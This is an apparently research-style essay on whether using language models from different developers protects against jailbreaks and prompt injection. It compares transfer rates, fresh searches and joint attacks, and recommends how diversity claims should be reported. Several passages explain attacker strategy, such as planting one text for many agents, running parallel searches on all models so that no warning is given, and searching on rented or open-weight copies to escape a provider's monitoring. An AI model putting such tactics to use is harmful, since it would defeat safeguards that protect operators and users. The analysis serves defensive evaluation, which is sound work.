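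The models were also small and old. Vicuna was easy to attack, so it failed often enough for its failures to be compared. Measurements of this kind are least reliable for well-defended systems, which matter most. On Llama 2, the evolutionary search succeeded on only about 15 percent of requests, and the correlations between repeated runs were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After the first two runs, the baseline was 0.50 and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. The third run lowered the baseline to 0.30, the average of the three correlations, and eight pairs exceeded that.

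The judge was another source of uncertainty. It refused to score 240 of 8,003 replies, and a second judge found that 167 of these were harmful. Counting all 240 as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. One of the researchers labelled 618 of the more doubtful replies by hand. Using these labels lowered the baseline from 0.620 to 0.594 but did not change the main conclusion. The study covered only single-turn jailbreaks, so its results may not apply to longer conversations or prompt injection.

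### Comparing models from different developers

Existing comparisons of models from different developers only partly establish whether their failures are independent. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) compares how often attacks succeeded on different models in five categories of harm. For pairs of small models, the correlations were between 0.69 and 0.97, except for pairs that included Phi-3.5-mini, where they were between −0.30 and 0.53. Most of the small models were therefore weak in the same categories. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, this alone would tend to make them fail together. But each correlation uses only five averages per model, so it cannot show whether two models fail on the same input.

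Research on ordinary mistakes has found that models from different developers make strongly similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong on one benchmark, although the two models had no publicly known connection. More accurate models also tended to share more errors. These results give reason to doubt that different vendors' models fail independently, but nobody chose the questions to cause mistakes, as an attacker would.

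A direct test would start with a common set of inputs, including ones that fail on both models. Researchers would run several attack methods on each model with the same budget, then send every resulting input to both. They would repeat each search at least three times, because two runs gave a misleading baseline on Llama 2. If the correlation between developers A and B were far below both the correlation between repeated runs on A and the correlation between repeated runs on B, that would be evidence of diversity.

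Difficulty is harder to control for, because two developers' models have no common undefended version. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), a study of wrong answers, offers a partial solution. It uses the results of all the other models to estimate how often each pair should agree by chance. Researchers could estimate the difficulty of a jailbreak in the same way. However, if every model has the same weakness, this method will treat it as difficulty and remove it from the result, so a study should report the correlation before and after the adjustment.

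The adjustment can reveal differences that the original correlation hides. Chang and colleagues compared models from separate training runs using 1,212 prompts that combined 300 requests with 91 attack templates. They estimated how effective each template was and how readily the models refused each request, then removed both effects. The correlation was higher for models from the same pretraining run than for models from different runs on the same data, by 0.210 before the adjustment and 0.525 after it. The models had looked more alike than they were because they all tended to refuse the same requests and be vulnerable to the same templates.

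Researchers would also need to compare pairs of models from the same developer. If those pairs fail together as often as pairs from different developers, switching developers adds little independence. Ideally, each developer would supply several models from separate training runs, so researchers could separate the developer's effect from the chance differences that Chang and colleagues found between runs. Researchers would also need to test the models without the providers' external filters, or report results with and without them. Otherwise, two models might appear diverse only because one provider had a better filter.

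The sample would have to be large. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, 100 requests gave a typical confidence interval 0.34 wide. Since the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, an interval 0.1 wide would take about 1,200 requests. The useful part of a sample can also be much smaller than the whole. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult questions, and one comparison had only 12 questions that both models got wrong, too few for a statistically significant result.

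Finally, researchers would have to attack each pair of models jointly, because an exploit designed to defeat both could exist even if they fail independently on a common set of inputs.

Even the simpler test may be impractical for the most robust models. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence between programs that almost never fail, and the same problem arises with models that are hard to attack. Suppose two models each fail on 0.5 percent of attempts, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 competition. If they fail independently, both fail on one attempt in 40,000. To be 99 percent confident that the joint rate is no higher than this, researchers would need about 184,000 attempts with no joint failures.

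## Which sense of shared vulnerability matters for which claim

Most operators could not carry out all of these measurements and do not need to. Which one matters depends on how an attack reaches the models and how the system combines their answers. The table gives four common cases.

| How the attack arrives | What the attacker can do | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One planted text that agents from many developers read | Write one input for all of them | Transfer rate |
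| Queries to each model in turn | Search afresh on every model | Shared susceptibility |
| One input to several models that vote or hold a veto | Search for an input that defeats enough of them at once | Joint attack |
| One input to a model the attacker can't query | Search on surrogates only | Transfer rate from those surrogates |

### One planted text, many readers

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a public web page, and agents from several companies, built on different models, read it. The attacker doesn't know which agents will visit and can't rewrite the page for each one, so the number of agents compromised depends on how well that one exploit transfers between models.

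An average transfer rate is a poor guide here, because exploits found on robust models transfer much more widely than those found on weak ones. A defender should plan for the best source model the attacker is likely to have used.

The attacker can also plant more than one text. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* estimates the smallest number of inputs that together break a given share of a group of models. Its procedure runs a joint attack on the whole group, sets aside the models that break, and repeats the attack on the rest. Breaking all eight models in a group of language models from five developers took an average of 5.4 inputs per request. The number fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained the models on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. In a less varied group of five Qwen models and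 one Llama model, the number fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

These are upper estimates, since a better search might need fewer inputs. Part of the decline may have come from models becoming easier to break individually. In a group of ten small models, however, training on DeepSeek-R1's answers reduced individual robustness by 5.3 percent, while the number of inputs needed to break 85 percent of the group fell by 15 percent. Models from different developers can therefore become easier to attack together if they learn from the same teacher.

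### Queries to each model in turn

Someone who wants forbidden information from a chatbot can open an account with every provider. If an exploit from one chatbot fails on the next, the attacker has lost one query and can start a new search. The attacker then needs that search to succeed within the budget.

This attacker often needs only one model to comply, so the effort required is that of the easiest successful search. Breaking every model takes the combined effort of all the searches, minus whatever warm starts save. The UK AI Security Institute's experts took 10 minutes to break the weaker of the two systems they timed, so an attacker satisfied with either system needs only those 10 minutes. Adding another provider to the market can't make this attacker's task harder, and it makes the task easier if the new model is the weakest.

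An attacker also needs a model that knows enough to help with the task. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay misuse until equally capable models become cheap and widely available. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and others can prepare. A claim about how hard it is to misuse AI for a particular task should therefore be based on whichever model capable of that task takes the least search effort to exploit.

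### A vote or a veto over one input

When several models vote or hold a veto, the attacker needs one input that defeats enough of them. The relevant test is therefore a joint attack, which may find such an input even if exploits rarely transfer, as in the experiment where one image broke eight models.

*N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes a software defence that runs several automatically varied versions of a program on the same inputs and monitors them for differences in behaviour, so an attacker must compromise every version with one input. If the designers can guarantee that no input exploits more than one version, that kind of attack is impossible, however long the attacker searches. Low transfer between language models does not give this guarantee, because it describes only the exploits that researchers have tried.

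Adding a second safeguard may also not help. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards in which either one could block the input, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. The best pair failed on 65.7 percent of attempts, while its stronger member failed on 64.7 percent. Most of these safeguards were nearly useless against that attack, so the result is weak evidence about pairs of good ones.

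A veto also increases wrongful refusals, because any one safeguard can block a harmless request. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards separately, 60 percent of harmless requests were refused under at least one of them. The figure would have been 81 percent if the refusals had been independent, and 39 percent, the rate for the strictest safeguard alone, if they had overlapped completely. Operators therefore want safeguards that miss different attacks but wrongly refuse the same harmless requests.

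### An attacker who cannot query the target

Some attackers cannot practise on the target. It may be a private model inside a company, or its operator may close an account after the first suspicious message. The attacker then has to prepare an exploit on surrogate models and may get only one try.

The relevant figure is the highest transfer rate from any surrogate the attacker could obtain, including any public model from which the target was derived. An average over many mostly unrelated models could be low even if most exploits transfer from one model closely related to the target.

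The number of targets in this category is easy to overestimate. An attacker who can't query a bank's assistant can often rent the underlying model from its provider, search for an exploit there, and then plant it where the assistant will read it. The attacker still won't know the bank's instructions and filters but no longer needs a surrogate for the model, so low transfer from open-weight models offers little protection.

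The 2026 competition gave participants even more information. They saw the conversation their text would be inserted into and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* notes that real attackers would usually have to discover these details themselves, so its success rates are higher than we should expect in ordinary use.

### All models fail, or at least one does

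"Diverse models are safer" can mean that they are less likely to all fail together, or that it is less likely that at least one will fail. One claim can be true when the other is false. Suppose that a planted text has a 10 percent chance of defeating any given model. The table compares agents that all use the same model with agents divided equally among ten models that fail independently.

| | One model | Ten models |
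|---|---|---|
| Average share of agents that fall | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that all fall | 10% | 0.00000001% |
| Chance that at least one falls | 10% | 65% |

Diversity nearly eliminates the chance that every system fails at once, but it makes at least one failure much more likely. The average loss stays the same. Diversity therefore helps hospitals that can take over one another's work, because patients are in most danger if every hospital's system fails at once. It is harmful if every agent can open the same customer database, because the attacker then needs to compromise only one agent.

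The average stays the same only because all the models in this example are equally robust. In practice, an operator who wants more variety may have to add weaker models. Of the attacks that the 2026 competition's organisers reran, 2.5 percent worked on Opus 4.5 and 53 percent on Qwen3 VL. If a company that used only Opus moved half its agents to Qwen, the average share of its agents that one of these attacks worked on would rise from 2.5 to about 28 percent. The chance that an attack worked on all of them would be at most 2.5 percent, and probably much lower.

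### Three providers after one has fallen

Suppose that three providers, A, B and C, serve different parts of a payment network, and an attacker has just broken A. The exploit has a 0.05 probability of working unchanged on B and the same probability of working on C. If these outcomes are independent, the probability that both B and C fall is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or one in 400. The attacker can also run a fresh search on each model, with a 0.6 probability of success. The probability that both fall is then

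0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

The chance of losing the whole network is 144 times as high, although the models and their weaknesses are the same.

Both calculations assume independence, which is unlikely to hold exactly. Some exploits are more general than others, and some requests are easier to carry out on any model. Suppose one exploit in ten is general and has a 0.5 probability of working on each model, while the rest never transfer. The average transfer rate is still 0.05. Suppose also that half of all requests are easy, with a 0.9 probability that a fresh search succeeds, and half are hard, with a probability of 0.3. The average success rate for a fresh search is still 0.6.

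| Outcome | Independent | Shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Old exploit breaks both B and C | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| Old exploit breaks at least one | 0.0975 | 0.075 |
| Fresh searches break both | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Fresh searches break at least one | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Shared difficulty makes it more likely that both models are broken and less likely that at least one is. It raises the chance of joint failure much more for the old exploit, which becomes ten times as likely to break both. With complete overlap, the old exploit would break both with probability 0.05, 20 times the probability under independence. For fresh searches, complete overlap would raise the probability of breaking both only from 0.36 to 0.6.

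The calculation for fresh searches has another weakness. A transfer rate is measured on exploits that have already beaten A, but researchers usually measure the success of a fresh search over all requests. A's fall is evidence that this request is one of the easy ones. If A's requests follow the same pattern, the probability that the request is easy rises from 0.5 to 0.75 once A has fallen. The probability that fresh searches break both B and C is then

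0.75 × 0.9² + 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.63.

An operator who multiplied the two average rates would have expected 0.36.

### The case that low transfer protects

People who value diversity can accept that a fresh search for an exploit often succeeds and still argue that low transfer offers protection. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley made an early version of this argument for ordinary software in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997). They modified a compiler, the program that turns source code into a working program, so that each compiled copy arranged its memory slightly differently. This disrupted a known attack on a printing program. The computers were still vulnerable, but an attacker would need to adapt the exploit to each one.

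Forrest and colleagues expected attacks to become much more expensive if each computer needed its own exploit. Only computers with valuable information would then be worth attacking, and their owners could afford stronger protection. Suppose there are 1,000 targets, each worth $20 to an attacker, and finding an exploit costs $300. The attacker makes $19,700 if one exploit works on all of them, but loses $280 per target if each needs its own.

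Searching for separate exploits also takes time. After the attacker breaks A, its developer can warn the developers of B and C, who may be able to fix the weakness before the attacker finds exploits for their models. Even without a fix, an operator can move work from A to a model that is still safe, which is impossible if one exploit breaks all three at once.

A search also gives defenders more chances to notice the attack. Suppose a provider detects each failed query with probability 0.01, independently of the others. An old exploit needs one query, but a search with 100 failed queries has a 63 percent chance of being noticed at least once. A provider that responds quickly could stop many searches before they succeed.

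### Address randomization

The opposing view is that a capable attacker will rerun the search, so low transfer is weak evidence of security. Experience with address randomization, a common way of making copies of the same software differ, gives some support to both views.

Address randomization places parts of a program at unpredictable locations in a computer's memory. Many attacks depend on knowing one of these locations, so an exploit prepared for one machine usually fails on another. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested this protection on a web server running on a 32-bit machine. Their program found the location by trying some of the 65,536 possibilities. It needed 32,768 guesses on average, which took 216 seconds. A fixed exploit would rarely have transferred between machines protected this way, but the same method could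 break each of them within minutes.

Changing the locations more often hardly helped. Even if the layout changes after every guess, the attack takes only twice as long. The average number of guesses rises to 65,536 because the attacker can no longer rule out wrong guesses and may repeat them.

Detecting the attack was easier than responding to it. Wrong guesses crashed parts of the server, which an operator could notice. But taking the server offline would deny service to its users, and leaving it running until a fix was ready would give the attacker time to succeed. Shacham and colleagues concluded that randomization on 32-bit machines would only slightly slow the spread of a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer.

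The figure of 216 seconds depended on the test conditions. On the Dailydave security mailing list, a contributor signing as Brad objected that the server accepted 150 connections at once, unlike other server programs, and that the researchers had chosen ideal conditions for the attack. The amount of randomness matters even more, because each additional bit doubles the number of possible locations. At the same speed, 16 more bits would increase the average time from 216 seconds to about 164 days. Shacham and colleagues thought the most promising solution was 64-bit machines, which have room for more randomness.

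Address randomization is still useful against attackers who have AI. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had written exploits in hours that experts said would have taken them weeks. The company expects such models to greatly weaken protections that only make an attack tedious, but it still counts randomization in the core of an operating system as a hard barrier. To get past it, Mythos Preview had to exploit a second flaw that revealed the memory locations.

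Diversity among AI models differs from address randomization in two ways. First, address randomization can give every machine its own layout, but a provider serves the same model to all its customers. If the 1,000 targets in the earlier example use ten models, the attacker needs ten searches, which cost $3,000 in total, and still makes $17,000. Second, model developers have no way to deliberately make a fresh search tens of thousands of times longer, as adding 16 bits of randomness to a layout does.

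### Cheap reruns and narrow patches

Automation weakens the cost argument further. If the cost of a search falls from $300 to $10, the attacker can profit even if each of the 1,000 targets needs its own search. FAR.AI's estimates for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that costs have not fallen this far for every model. Cost can still be an obstacle to attacking well-defended models, but only because the search is difficult, and a low transfer rate does not measure that difficulty.

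The arguments about time depend on the attacker using the first exploit before looking for the others. An attacker with automated searches can run them on A, B and C at the same time and use none of the exploits until all three searches have succeeded. A's failure then gives no advance warning about B and C, and the operator has no safe model to switch to. The three can fail within minutes of each other even if no exploit transfers between them.

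Detection remains useful because automating a search doesn't reduce the number of failed queries it makes. But the provider has to connect queries from different accounts and act before the search succeeds. If the attacker searches on a rented copy of the model, only the model's provider can notice, and the company under attack will see nothing until the finished exploit arrives. Nobody can monitor a search on an open-weight model, which the attacker can run privately.

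Patches can also make models look more diverse without making them much safer. Suppose A's developer shares its exploit with B and C, and both block that exact text. The probability that the exploit transfers falls from 0.05 to zero. But if the patch doesn't affect other exploits of the same kind, the probability that fresh searches break both models is still 0.36. Alotaibi and Ahmed's likelihood filter, which stopped a known suffix but no fluent prompts, had the same limitation. The proper test of a patch is to rerun the search after installing it.

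A patch that blocks a whole class of exploits would be more valuable than one that blocks a single exploit, because it could lower both the transfer rate and the success of fresh searches. The UK AI Security Institute attributes improvements in some companies' safeguards to faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks, along with better training and monitoring. Developers can't repair open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so an old exploit remains useful against those copies.

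Low transfer therefore protects best against people who copy exploits and can't search for their own, and against planted texts that reach models they were not designed for. It protects much less against an attacker who can prepare a separate exploit for each model in advance. The argument that low transfer makes attackers do more work is weakest for AI, because an exploit found in one search can work against all of a provider's customers.

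### What a diversity claim should report

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* recommends measuring how models behave instead of counting vendors, and checking the result against a failure that matters. For a claim about security, that failure is a successful attack under stated conditions.

A report should include:

- **The system.** It should name the model versions and filters, and state how the system combines their decisions. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same safeguards in a different order as a different system.
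- **The attacker's access.** Readers need to know whether the attacker had the weights, could query each model, or worked only from surrogates, and what feedback the attacker received.
- **The method, budget and judge.** The budget should cover queries, computation and expert time for each model, including any work carried over from an earlier search.
- **The repeat-run baseline.** For transfer, this is how often an exploit works again on its source. For separate searches, it is how closely repeated runs on one model agree about which requests succeed.
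- **Results for all three questions.** These are how often exploits transfer, how often fresh searches succeed on each model and on the same requests, and what a joint attack achieves against the system's actual rule for combining decisions.

Papers should report transfer results separately for each source model. For a large group of models, it is also useful to report how many inputs it takes to break each share of the group, from one model to all of them.

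Alotaibi and Ahmed add that a diversity estimate from a weak attacker should count as an upper limit, since a stronger attacker may find weaknesses that the models share. A result of zero successful attacks needs similar caution. When all 300 attempts failed against their full set of seven safeguards around Llama 2, they reported no successful attack within the budget rather than a failure rate of zero.

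A report on models B and C might state that an attacker with 100 queries per request broke each model on 60 percent of requests. Exploits found on B worked on C 5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when rerun on B. Separate searches on the two models succeeded on the same requests about as often as repeated searches on one model. For 10 percent of requests, a joint attack with the same budget found a single input that broke both models.

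From these results, an operator could reasonably claim that an exploit made for B will seldom work on C, and that requiring both models to approve an action blocks most attacks of this kind. The operator could not claim that C would be a safe replacement after an attacker had broken B. The 5 percent transfer rate alone would have supported only the claim about B's exploits.
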